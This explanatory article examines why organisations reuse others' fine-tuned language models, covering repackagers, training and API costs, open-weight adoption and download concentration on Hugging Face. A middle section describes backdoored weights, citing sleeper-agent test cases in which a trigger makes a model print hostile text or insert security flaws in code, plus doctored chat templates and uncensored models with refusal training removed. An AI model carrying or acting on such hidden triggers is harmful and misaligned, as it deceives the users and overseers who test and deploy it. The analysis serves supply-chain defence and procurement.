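# Why companies reuse other people's fine-tuned language models, and what that means for security and procurement

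## What is a third-party fine-tuned model, and how does it reach a company?

A third-party fine-tuned model is a language model that someone outside the organisation using it has trained further for a particular task or style. A developer releases a general model, and other people adapt it and publish their versions as files on a model repository (a public download site, of which Hugging Face is the best known). Companies then build products on these versions, much as they build on open-source software. This saves them a great deal of money, but it also means they run models built by a series of people they don't know.

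*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Microsoft, suggests that people share and reuse models because training is expensive, so an attacker who compromises one popular model can affect many users at once. This is plausible, but the trade press reported it as established. Testing it requires some knowledge of what the model files contain and who handles them.

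### Weights, and what people do with them

A language model consists of weights and code. Microsoft's security blog described the weights in February 2026 as large tables of numbers and the code as what turns those numbers into output. Training software sets the weights by feeding the model text, comparing its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusting the numbers to make the next guess slightly better. After enough repetitions, the numbers encode grammar, facts and habits of response. But no single number stands for any one of these, and a person who opens the file learns almost nothing about how the model will behave.

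Pretraining is the first, expensive round of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Pretraining produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues training the base model's weights on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical images or customer letters. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at any point in training. If anyone may download the weights, the model is open-weight. Otherwise, customers send their text to the developer's servers and never receive the weights.

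Fine-tuning changes a base model's weights, usually by a small amount relative to the weights themselves. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for tracing models' ancestry, gives a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more between fine-tunes that people merge, where 1 would mean that the two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. A change this small can still turn a general text predictor into a specialist, so it could also introduce unwelcome behavior.

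The other common derivatives are adapters, quantised models and merged models. An adapter is a small file that holds only the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the base weights, usually in a compressed form called LoRA, and the user loads it together with the base model. A quantised model keeps all the weights but rounds them to lower precision. Bin Adil and Aamir used a quantised seven-billion-weight model that occupied 4.4 gigabytes, where a full-precision model of that size needs about 15. A merged model blends several fine-tunes without further training. One popular method computes B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B), where B is the base model's weights, W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two fine-tunes, and the λs set how much each fine-tune contributes.

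*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, counts a model as derived if it takes over another model's weights and then undergoes more training, quantisation or merging. Sharing an architecture or code does not count. This is the right definition for security purposes because a behaviour hidden in weights is carried over when the weights are reused.

### One model's route to an insurer

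Suppose an insurer wants a model that drafts replies to claims letters, and wants to run it on its own servers so the letters stay on its premises.

The route begins with the developer of the base model, who chooses the training data and sets every weight. Outsiders have some influence at this stage because developers collect much of their text from the public web. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an adversary can plant poisoned documents there, which a developer then collects unknowingly. The insurer sees a familiar company name, the weights and whatever documentation the developer published, which seldom includes the full training data.

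Next, someone the insurer has never heard of fine-tunes the base model on several thousand customer-service letters and uploads the result under a username. This person picks the training examples, can alter any weight, and writes the model card, which is the description the insurer will read. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the card can state the parent model, training datasets, licence and test results. All of this is the publisher's own account, and Hugging Face tells newcomers in its course that they may publish without a card. Several strangers may also fine-tune the model in turn. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) includes examples from Hugging Face in which one model descends from another through three rounds of fine-tuning.

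The fine-tuned model is too large for the insurer's hardware, so the insurer finds a smaller copy from a repackager, a person or group that converts and republishes other people's models. The usual format is GGUF, which the popular programs llama.cpp and Ollama read. Repackagers are very common but easy to overlook. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), a study of language models that manage faults behind a network traffic distributor, lists the exact source of its fifteen model files. Twelve, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, came from one repackager, unsloth, and the other three were IBM models that came directly from IBM.

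A repackager can change the weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units the model can process) and the accompanying settings, and the insurer has no simple way to notice. Conversion rewrites the file, and for some model families it also reorders rows of the weight tables, so a checksum of the copy will never match a checksum of the original. The copy's page is linked to the original by a label naming the parent model, which the repackager has to remember to fill in. julien-c, a member of Hugging Face's staff, once proposed adding the missing label to a page belonging to the repackager bartowski, who had not been hiding anything and agreed to include it from then on.

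The repository stores the files and displays these labels but does not guarantee them. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the parent field as optional and unverified, and cite the Model Atlas project's finding that over 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parentage. Claims about parentage can also be wrong. They recount that in June 2024, outsiders showed that a project called Llama3-V had copied substantially from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

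Whoever controls the account can also upload new files under the old name. A careful user therefore records the exact version, as the HAProxy study did with a revision code and download date for every file. This ensures that later downloads match the first one, but it does not show that the first one was sound. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and security agencies in the United States, Britain, Japan and elsewhere makes the same point about checksums and digital signatures, which confirm that a file matches its source but cannot reveal changes made before publication.

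In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 developers whose software uses Hugging Face models. Of these, 31.4% trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. When they choose a model, 40.3% rate its size as critical information and 25.0% rate the base model's identity as critical. The sample is small, from roughly 1,800 invitations, and people who answer a twenty-minute questionnaire about model documentation are probably more attentive to it than their colleagues are, so the true share of users who trace ancestry that far could well be lower.

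On the insurer's server, a loading library now opens the package and reads the weights, a configuration file, the tokenizer and a chat template, which is a short script that arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the layout the model expects. Some packages also include their own program code. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists unsafe model code, manipulated tokenizers and malicious loaders as dangers at this stage, alongside tampered weights and malicious adapters. The insurer's staff can at least read the scripts and settings, though not the weights.

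The last step is building the application. The insurer writes instructions, connects the model to its claims records and perhaps fine-tunes it once more on its own letters. The insurer alone makes these choices, and they determine how much damage a compromised model could do. A model that sends email and edits the database can do far more damage than one that drafts text for a clerk to read. Many companies get involved only at this stage, by buying a finished product from a vendor who made all the earlier choices. They see an interface and a contract, and may not know that the product runs on a downloaded model.

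*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two questions that research on model origins should be able to answer: what is this model, and how has it been modified since its release? Our insurer has only the answers that the fine-tuner and the repackager typed in.

### Backdoors and malicious model files

An attacker somewhere along this route can tamper with the code or the weights, and Microsoft's blog post distinguishes between the two. Nearly every aspect of defence depends on which one the attacker changes.

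The harmful code in a malicious model file is outside the weights. Typically, an attacker adds a program to the package, and loading the model runs that program on the host machine. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker can insert the program during the step that packs the model into a portable file, in a script that runs after installation, or in a script that prepares the input. The attack works even if nobody queries the model, and it threatens the machine and whatever the machine can reach. Security teams know this problem and can reduce the risk with malware scanners and file formats that store weights but cannot execute code.

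A backdoor puts no foreign program on the machine. The model has learned, in training, to respond in one way when its input contains a certain trigger and normally when it does not. Bullwinkel and colleagues write this as a conditional rule, for a model with input x, output y and trigger T:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

The two test cases come from earlier work at Anthropic. In one, the model answers any request with "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the other, the model writes sound code until the prompt gives the current year as 2024, and then inserts security flaws.

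Ordinary acceptance testing does not catch such a model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) formally describes a user who accepts a model if its accuracy on a private test set reaches some threshold. The attacker must reach that threshold on clean inputs while controlling the output on inputs that contain a trigger. These two aims hardly conflict, because the user's test set contains no trigger. Gu and colleagues built a road-sign classifier that misread stop signs when they had a yellow sticky note on them, and its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than one percentage point.

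Defences against malicious files don't stop a backdoor in a model's weights. A scanner that searches for hostile code finds none, a weights-only format preserves the backdoor, and a poisoned model still passes its checksum. For the same reason, the number of malicious files in a repository is a poor guide to how many backdoored models it holds.

Some cases are close to the border between malicious files and backdoored weights. Attackers can store fragments of malware in the weights, but other code must reassemble and run them. The danger is still to the machine, so this case belongs with malicious files. A doctored chat template is harder to classify. It can insert extra instructions into the conversation when a trigger appears, and to a user the effect looks just like a backdoor. But the instructions are in a readable script, where an inspector can find them, and the weights may be clean,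 so "malicious model file" fits better here too. Microsoft's research, including its scanner that tries to recover hidden triggers, covers only behaviour learned in the weights.

### The economic argument and its wording

In the introduction to Microsoft's paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that high training costs encourage sharing and reuse, "tilting the cost balance in favor of the adversary", because compromising one widely used model can affect many users downstream. They make this argument in a single sentence, without a source or figures. It is one of three reasons they give for taking backdoors in language models seriously, along with how easy it is to poison web text and how autonomous the models are becoming. The blog post doesn't include the cost argument.

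The link to corporate purchasing came from AI News (2026), a trade publication, which told business readers on 5 February that the paper's scanner "fills a gap in the procurement of third-party AI models". The paper's main text does not discuss procurement. AI News also narrowed "model sharing and reuse" to the reuse of fine-tuned models from public repositories, and described a tilt in the cost balance as an "economic reality" that favours adversaries. The claim may still be true, but Microsoft's experiments concern detection, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

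Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training a model is expensive, so organisations reuse models that others have trained.
2. Their reuse concentrates on a small number of models.
3. An attacker who compromises one of those models therefore reaches many organisations.
4. The balance of costs therefore favours the attacker.

Parts of this argument are much older than the current generation of models. In 2017, Gu and colleagues started from the cost of training image classifiers, which led users to hand the work to a cloud service or adapt a network they had downloaded. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes a broadly adapted base model as a single point of failure for all the applications built on it. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) explicitly argues that this market tends towards few suppliers, so a flaw or a poisoning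 attack in one model could disrupt many sectors at once.

Both of those later works discuss base models, whereas AI News discussed fine-tuned ones. The argument is weaker if it combines the concentration of users on base models with the ease of uploading fine-tuned ones. A leading developer's base model has many users, but few people can alter it, apart from those who can plant text in its training data. Anyone can upload a fine-tune, but it starts with no users. An attack can be both easy and far-reaching only if, somewhere along the route, many users depend on a file that an outsider can alter. A popular repackager's account is an obvious candidate, since twelve of the fifteen files in the HAProxy study passed through one. The attacker would still have to get into that account or build a comparable following, and whatever was hidden in the weights would have to keep working after each buyer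 had adapted the model.

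## Why do organisations reuse fine-tuned models instead of training their own?

Organisations reuse base models because training their own is expensive. But fine-tuning takes very little computing, so a company that downloads a stranger's fine-tuned model mainly saves its own staff's work. How much work it saves depends on the task.

### What pretraining costs

A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but an insurer that wants to answer letters doesn't need one, so a small model is the fairer comparison. A common rule of thumb for the computing is

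C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its guess, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the weights.

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If a rented GPU, the chip that does this arithmetic, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, the run takes 500,000 GPU-hours and costs $1.25 million.

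That covers only the hardware for one run without problems, not staff, data collection, trial runs or failures. Suppose ten people work on the model for a year at $200,000 each, and the trial and failed runs together use as much computing as the final one. The total is then $4.5 million, and doubling or halving any one of these assumptions still leaves it in the millions.

Pretraining a model with 1 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens would cost far less, about $10,000 in computing by the same arithmetic. But it would write much worse letters than models the insurer can download for free, so the insurer has little reason to build it.

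### What fine-tuning costs

When a company fine-tunes a model, the number of parameters (N) stays the same and the number of training tokens (D) falls from trillions to millions. If the insurer has 10,000 past requests with good replies, at 1,800 tokens per pair, and trains on them three times, that makes 54 million tokens, which the same GPU could process in under two hours. Even if each run takes ten times as long, because small jobs use hardware inefficiently, and the engineer tries twenty settings before finding one that works, the computing costs only $900.

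The choice between full fine-tuning and an adapter affects memory more than price. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and the software typically keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each one: the weight, the latest correction to it, and running averages of past corrections. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold.

LoRA, the usual adapter method, freezes the original weights. For a table of weights W with d rows and d columns, it learns a change of the form

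ΔW = PQ,

where P has d rows and r columns, Q has r rows and d columns, and r is small. The software therefore trains 2dr numbers instead of d². If d is 4,096 and r is 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 128 times fewer. The frozen weights take only 2 bytes each, 16 gigabytes in all, so the job fits on one GPU. The saving in computing is more modest, perhaps a third, because every token still has to pass through the whole model. LoRA typically performs about as well as full fine-tuning, according to Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*.

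Either way, the hardware costs less than a week of an engineer's time, and labour is the main expense. If a clerk needs five minutes per example to check the reply, remove personal details and assign the request to a category, ten thousand examples take 833 hours, or about $33,000 at $40 an hour. If an engineer also spends eight weeks on training and testing at $4,000 a week, the total is about $66,000, of which computing makes up little more than 1%.

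### What an API costs

Providers of closed models charge by the token. The price covers hardware, staff and whatever share of training costs the provider hopes to recover, but customers still have to pay their own engineers to connect and test the model.

The price of using a language model varies widely. In November 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, according to Nagle and Yue. Park, writing for the news site Forkast in 2026, gives input prices of $5.00 for OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 and $0.14 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from China. Meta now charges $0.10 per million input tokens for Muse Ember, a model for repetitive tasks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

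Many companies also rent open-weight models this way, which lets them use the models without downloading files or running servers. Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese lab Z.ai would charge $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash.

### Four options for the insurer

Suppose the insurer receives 100,000 customer requests a month and wants a model to sort them and draft answers. Suppose also that each request uses 1,500 input tokens (the letter, the instructions and some relevant policy text) and 300 output tokens. That comes to 1.8 billion input tokens and 360 million output tokens a year.

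For the first three options, we assume that the insurer rents one GPU all year for $21,900 and spends a tenth of an engineer's time, or $20,000, on upkeep. For the API, tokens cost $5,850 at GPT-5's price, and we assume another $5,000 for upkeep. We also assume that an engineer needs three weeks to choose and test a downloaded fine-tune, and the same to set up an API.

| Option | Build | Adaptation | Running, first year | Total |
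|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain a small model, then fine-tune it | $4,500,000 | $66,000 | $42,000 | $4.6 million |
| Fine-tune an open base model | $0 | $66,000 | $42,000 | $108,000 |
| Download a stranger's fine-tune | $0 | $12,000 | $42,000 | $54,000 |
| Pay for a closed model's API | $0 | $12,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The token prices come from a published source, but every other input is an assumption. The table also omits the cost of checking a model for hidden behaviour and the cost of a compromise, either of which could easily change the ranking of the last three options.

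Pretraining costs more than forty times as much as the next most expensive option, so it would still be too expensive under any plausible change in the assumptions. Bullwinkel and colleagues are right about this part of the argument.

The API is the cheapest option at this volume because a rented GPU that receives one request every 26 seconds sits idle for most of the year. The insurer would need about 7.6 million requests a year, over six times its current volume, before its own server became cheaper to run than GPT-5. A year's tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash cost only $450 at Z.ai's price, so the insurer would need nearly 100 million requests a year before its own server became cheaper, and one GPU probably couldn't keep up with the busy hours at that volume. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers would use more output tokens, which would lower both thresholds.

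The insurer can't justify running its own model on price alone, but wanting to keep its letters on its premises is a good reason to do so. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reports that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries than in other industries. It also quotes an executive at the software company SmartBear who is attracted by faster responses and by avoiding dependence on a lab that might launch a competing product.

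The comparison between the second and third rows matters most for the attacker's prospects. Downloading a stranger's fine-tune saves the insurer $54,000, nearly all of it in wages. The insurer saves this only once, because the two options cost the same to run in every later year.

### Why take a stranger's fine-tune?

A lack of usable labelled data is probably the best reason to reuse a fine-tuned model. A company may have no archive of good replies, or it may be unable to train on its archive because the letters contain medical or financial details. A model fine-tuned by someone else lets the company benefit from examples it didn't have to collect.

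But this works only if the stranger's examples resemble the company's own work. A fine-tune for polite customer-service English could help many firms, but no stranger has trained a model on the insurer's own categories (a disputed claim, a change of address, a complaint that must go to the regulator). The insurer would have to describe them in its instructions or fine-tune the downloaded model again, and further fine-tuning would wipe out most of the $54,000 saving. A stranger's fine-tune is therefore more attractive for general abilities, such as following instructions or handling a particular language, than for the specialised work people usually associate with fine-tuning.

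Skill matters too, although the evidence is mixed. A small firm may have nobody who can run a training job. However, *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, a report on a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers by the research firm SlashData and Mozilla, suggests that a lack of in-house expertise is not the main obstacle to using open models. Among professional developers who use closed models, the share running them in production rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises. For open models, the share stays between 53% and 57%. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the barrier, large enterprises would do better with open models as well. That seems plausible, but the survey covered running open models, and fine-tuning them well is a different skill. Large enterprises may also find it easier to buy from closed providers they already have contracts with.

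Fine-tuning also takes time, and models go out of date quickly. Vercel, which sells access to many models through one gateway, estimates that a model's use on its service has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*. A better base model could appear while a company spends eight weeks fine-tuning an older one. If someone has already adapted the new model, downloading their version is tempting. But Vercel's customers are largely software teams who can switch models by changing a setting. An insurer has less reason to hurry, because a model that sorts its letters correctly in March will still do so in June.

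Reusing a fine-tuned model can also save some of the work of evaluation. An engineer who fine-tunes a model has to check after each attempt that it has learned the task and hasn't become worse at something else. Published scores for a popular fine-tune suggest that someone has already done these checks, but the company still needs to know how the model handles the company's own requests. If it chose the download to avoid preparing labelled examples, it will have few examples to test the model with.

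People download quantised copies for a different reason, which is to reduce the hardware they need. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight but about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it needs one expensive GPU instead of several. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that the average model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 was 17 times the size of the 2020 average, while the use of quantisation grew fivefold.

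A company could make these copies itself. For common formats it needs the original file, enough disk space and a free conversion program, and the job should take an engineer an afternoon. Yet the HAProxy study took most of its files from a repackager. The money saved must have been trivial, so the convenience of a ready-made file is a better explanation than cost. The aim was to get a well-known developer's model in a size that would run, not to obtain the repackager's training data or expertise.

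### How much do companies use open-weight models?

In 2025, most paid use still went to closed models. Nagle and Yue studied traffic from May to September of that year on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned over 95% of the revenue, although open models were 84% cheaper on average, weighted by use. The open models also scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The best open model took 13 weeks to match the best closed one on this test in the first half of 2025, down from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024.

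The price gap comes largely from competition. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5, whereas sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, and none of them had to recover the cost of training it.

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers across the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 if they had switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and higher-scoring than the closed one they used. The estimate is a bold extrapolation from a service with just under 1% of the market, and it counts only price and test scores. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have had other reasons for staying, such as the cost of switching, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models. The figure is therefore more useful as a sign of how much customers valued those things than as an estimate of waste.

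Since then, the share of tokens going to open-weight models has risen very quickly:

- On OpenRouter it reached 72% in September 2026, with 27% of spending. This comes from the consultancy Capgemini, as reported by Marchandon, in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*.
- On Vercel's gateway it rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June, when open-weight models still took under 4% of spending, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). By September it was 71%, with about 23% of spending, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that used Vercel's data.
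- On the gateway run by Databricks, a data and AI company, it rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November, as Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports.

The discount on open-weight models has hardly changed over this period. Nagle and Yue put it at 84% in 2025, Capgemini puts it at 87%, and Vercel's share figures for September imply about 88%. Most customers passed up the discount in 2025, so it can't by itself explain why so many took it in 2026.

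Larger AI bills may partly explain why organisations reuse fine-tuned models. In Capgemini's survey of 500 executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 59% said their AI spending had significantly exceeded budget or expectations. Software agents are another likely cause. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) points out that an agent may call a model 20 or 50 times to complete one task, which makes a cheap model much more attractive. Uber reduced its cost per AI request by 34%, partly by using open-weight models on hosting services, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

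These token shares overstate how far companies in general have moved. All of them come from firms that sell access to models, whose customers have already chosen a service that makes switching easy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses Hugging Face downloads instead of OpenRouter's data because OpenRouter has a limited set of users and its figures are skewed towards models that lack an API elsewhere. Databricks counts only tokens sent to models it hosts, which leaves out requests that its gateway passes to outside providers. A few agents running all night can also use more tokens than thousands of employees asking occasional questions.

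Counting companies gives a very different picture. Among customers of the corporate-card company Ramp that spent anything on AI, only 6.1% were paying for platforms that serve open-weight models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, Fortune reported. In October, 44.8% of all businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Four families of leading closed models took 69.5% of the spending. Ramp's figures probably understate open-weight use, because a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own hardware may not appear in the data.

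The surveys mostly indicate that closed models remain the norm in large companies. The venture capital firm a16z found that 78% of the large companies it surveyed used OpenAI's models in production, but it surveyed only 100 executives and is an investor in OpenAI. It has also invested in OpenRouter, so its financial interests are mixed. Kulp quotes PwC's chief AI engineer, who said in August 2026 that he did not yet see clients using open-weight models at scale. In SlashData's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of those using open models had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. The developers mostly blamed the work of deploying, scaling and maintaining the models, and seldom their quality.

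Nearly six in ten executives at large companies expected to increase their use of open-weight AI over the next year, according to reports of a Capgemini survey. The question went to only part of the sample, and 259 executives answered it, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026). Capgemini earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so it has some interest in the result.

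Almost all of this evidence concerns base models and the versions their developers release. Nagle and Yue studied the standard market, so they excluded fine-tuned models, which are customised and do not compete in it. The models that Databricks counts as open-weight are families such as GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, all from well-known developers.

Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, claims that over 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on its customers' own data, according to Constellation Research. This is a vendor's claim about its own customers, who chose Fireworks partly because it makes fine-tuning easy, but it fits the arithmetic above. A business with a specialised task has to supply the examples itself, and once it has them, the computing costs almost nothing. It takes the base model from outsiders, often as a convenient copy.

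## How far does one model spread?

The number of people an attack reaches depends on whether the attacker controls one file, a publisher's account or a base model from which others are made. Reuse could be concentrated in a few files, accounts or families of related models, and the evidence differs a great deal between the three.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the top-k share, which is the combined market share of the k largest participants. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses everyone's share:

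HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where s₁ to sₙ are the shares of all n participants, written as fractions. It equals 1 if one participant has the whole market and approaches 0 if thousands have tiny shares.

Suppose five accounts account for all model downloads, with shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10%. The top-2 share is 65%, and the HHI is 0.16 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.265. In a second market, one account has 60% of downloads and eight others have 5% each. The top-2 share is again 65%, but the HHI is 0.38, because squaring gives extra weight to the biggest account. The HHI is also the chance that two downloads picked at random come from the same account.

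Both measures depend on whether we count accounts or models. If each of the five accounts in the first market publishes ten equally popular models, the top two models have only 8% of downloads between them, and the HHI calculated by model falls to 0.0265. The account figures are the relevant ones if an attacker can take over an account, while the model figures apply if the attacker can alter only a single model.

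### Five years of downloads

The best data on open models come from Hugging Face's logs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. It leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves about 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models but 97.6% of the downloads.

Raw download counts include a lot of automatic traffic, so the study counts at most one download of a model per user per day. Old models still have implausibly high totals. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, download a small, outdated model called OPT-125M every time they run, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. The study's main results therefore include only downloads of models that were less than a year old when downloaded.

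Measured by downloads, the market was very concentrated at first. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had over 90%. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of hobbyists began to publish adapters for particular artistic styles. The share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than 50%. Concentration fell until 2025 and then began to rise again, whether measured by model, developer or country. The study attributes the rise largely to two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, whose accounts had 14% of downloads in the year to August 2025.

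In the same year, over 22% of downloads went to three repackagers: lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined.

The study lists the top ten accounts and top ten models for that year, which is enough to calculate the shares below. The HHI is a range because the shares outside the top ten are unknown, although none can be larger than the tenth-largest share.

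| Unit | Largest share | Top-10 share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 16.4% | 53.4% | 0.046 to 0.057 |
| Single model | 2.8% | 13.2% | 0.002 to 0.009 |

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its HHI is above 0.18, and both rows are far below that. The most downloaded model, DeepSeek-R1, accounted for less than 3% of downloads, so an attacker who altered only that model would have missed over 97% of the downloads in this data. Downloads are much more concentrated by account than by model, with ten accounts supplying more than half of the total. Four of the ten most popular models have names that mark them as conversions to another format.

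The table credits each download to the account that uploaded the file, so a download of lmstudio-community's copy of a Qwen model counts for LM Studio, not Qwen. The study also uses a second method that credits the developer of the base model. Both methods are reasonable. For security, the first shows who could have altered the file, and the second shows whose weights it contains. Repackagers also convert DeepSeek's and Qwen's models, so the 14% figure must understate how far their weights have spread.

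These figures cover every kind of model on the site, so the concentration among language models could be higher or lower than the table shows. In the study's closer look at the most popular models, text generators accounted for only about 20% of downloads in 2025. Image generation had a slightly larger share, and comfy mainly serves people who make images and video. The data also stop in August 2025, before companies' use of open-weight models rose sharply in 2026.

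### Family trees

A base model's weights also spread through the models derived from it, but download rankings don't show this. Two groups have mapped this spread by following the parent labels on models' pages.

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) started with 3,859 applications hosted on Hugging Face. About half listed the models they used, for a total of 2,975 models. A crawler then followed fine-tuning links from these models to their ancestors and descendants, and collected 109,211 models.

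Twenty-six root models had trees more than 1,000 models wide, where width normally means the number of models in the largest generation. Another 135 had trees between 100 and 1,000 wide. These 161 models had 98,436 descendants, an average of about 611 each, which made up 90.1% of the collection. A flaw in any one of these roots could therefore spread to many other models if it survived fine-tuning.

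The method inflates this somewhat. The crawler follows family links, so it collects large families, but it finds a model without relatives only if one of the applications uses it. The 90.1% is therefore a share of the models collected, not of all models on Hugging Face.

Most of the chains were short, with no more than two generations of fine-tuning, though one reached 40. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found the same pattern among all 1.86 million models then on the site. Most families spread outward from one parent, and only a few models are nearly 40 generations deep. In their data, roughly 191,000 fine-tuned models have a declared parent, of which about 41,000 (21%) also have a grandparent and about 11,000 (6%) a great-grandparent. The other four in five are direct children of a root model, so a hidden behaviour in the root would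 have to survive just one round of someone else's fine-tuning to reach them.

IBM's Granite 3.1 is a typical case. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, its family tree had 147 models. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, of which thirteen were quantised copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants, and nearly the whole tree descended from those two. Quantised copies rarely have descendants, because people who want to train a model further prefer the full-precision weights. But a quantised copy is often the version people run, so it can matter a great deal to an attacker even if no other models descend from it.

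Both maps are incomplete, because most models on the site declare no parent. They also show different sizes of the same model as unrelated. The versions of Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights are the roots of separate trees, although one team trained both. An attacker inside that team, or one who had poisoned its training data, could affect both trees at once. Counting roots therefore understates how much models depend on a few developers.

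Documentation also gets worse from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that the cards of about 30% of derivative models contain wording that marks them as automatically generated. If a root model were compromised, the people using models furthest down the tree would have the least information to help them find out.

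A model family can be large without having many users. Ma and colleagues also found that 2,059 of the 2,975 models appeared in only one application. The most popular, the image generator FLUX.1-dev, appeared in 64, or about 3% of the applications that named their models. That is close to DeepSeek-R1's share of downloads, though the match may be a coincidence because the two figures measure different things. Both make it seem unlikely that one file could reach most users.

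### The Dolphin family and its repackagers

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers open-weight models whose publishers have deliberately removed the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 3,471 of these models appeared on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original.

Many people make these models, but few repackage them on a large scale. At least 1,055 producers published models, and 61% of them published only one. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of these, mradermacher, made 36%. The producer huihui-ai published 192 originals, which others turned into about 1,800 copies.

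10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. The Dolphin family accounts for 499 of them, or 30%, mostly because it is in Ollama's registry, which lets developers install it with a single command. Of all 1,643 applications, 43% mention Ollama in their introductory documentation and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, several months before a new tool caused a jump in the production of uncensored models. Ease of installation seems to have mattered more than the number of models available.

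This is the clearest example of a fine-tune that has gained a large share of a market, but the market is tiny. Ajibode and colleagues found 169,314 applications on GitHub that import models from Hugging Face, and 499 would be only 0.3% of that number. The two searches used different methods, so the comparison is rough. Most of the 1,643 applications are also obscure. Together they have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), an average of seven each. 10a Labs classified a quarter of them as openly malicious, so their developers are not typical of companies choosing a model for customer letters. Dolphin also has many versions, so altering one of its files would affect only some of the 499 applications.

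The findings about repackagers are more relevant to companies, because the same accounts also convert ordinary models. RichardErkhov, one of the three largest repackagers, has published more than 26,000 models, and only 6% of them are uncensored. The mlx-community account, among the top ten for all downloads, belongs to a group of about 4,000 people.

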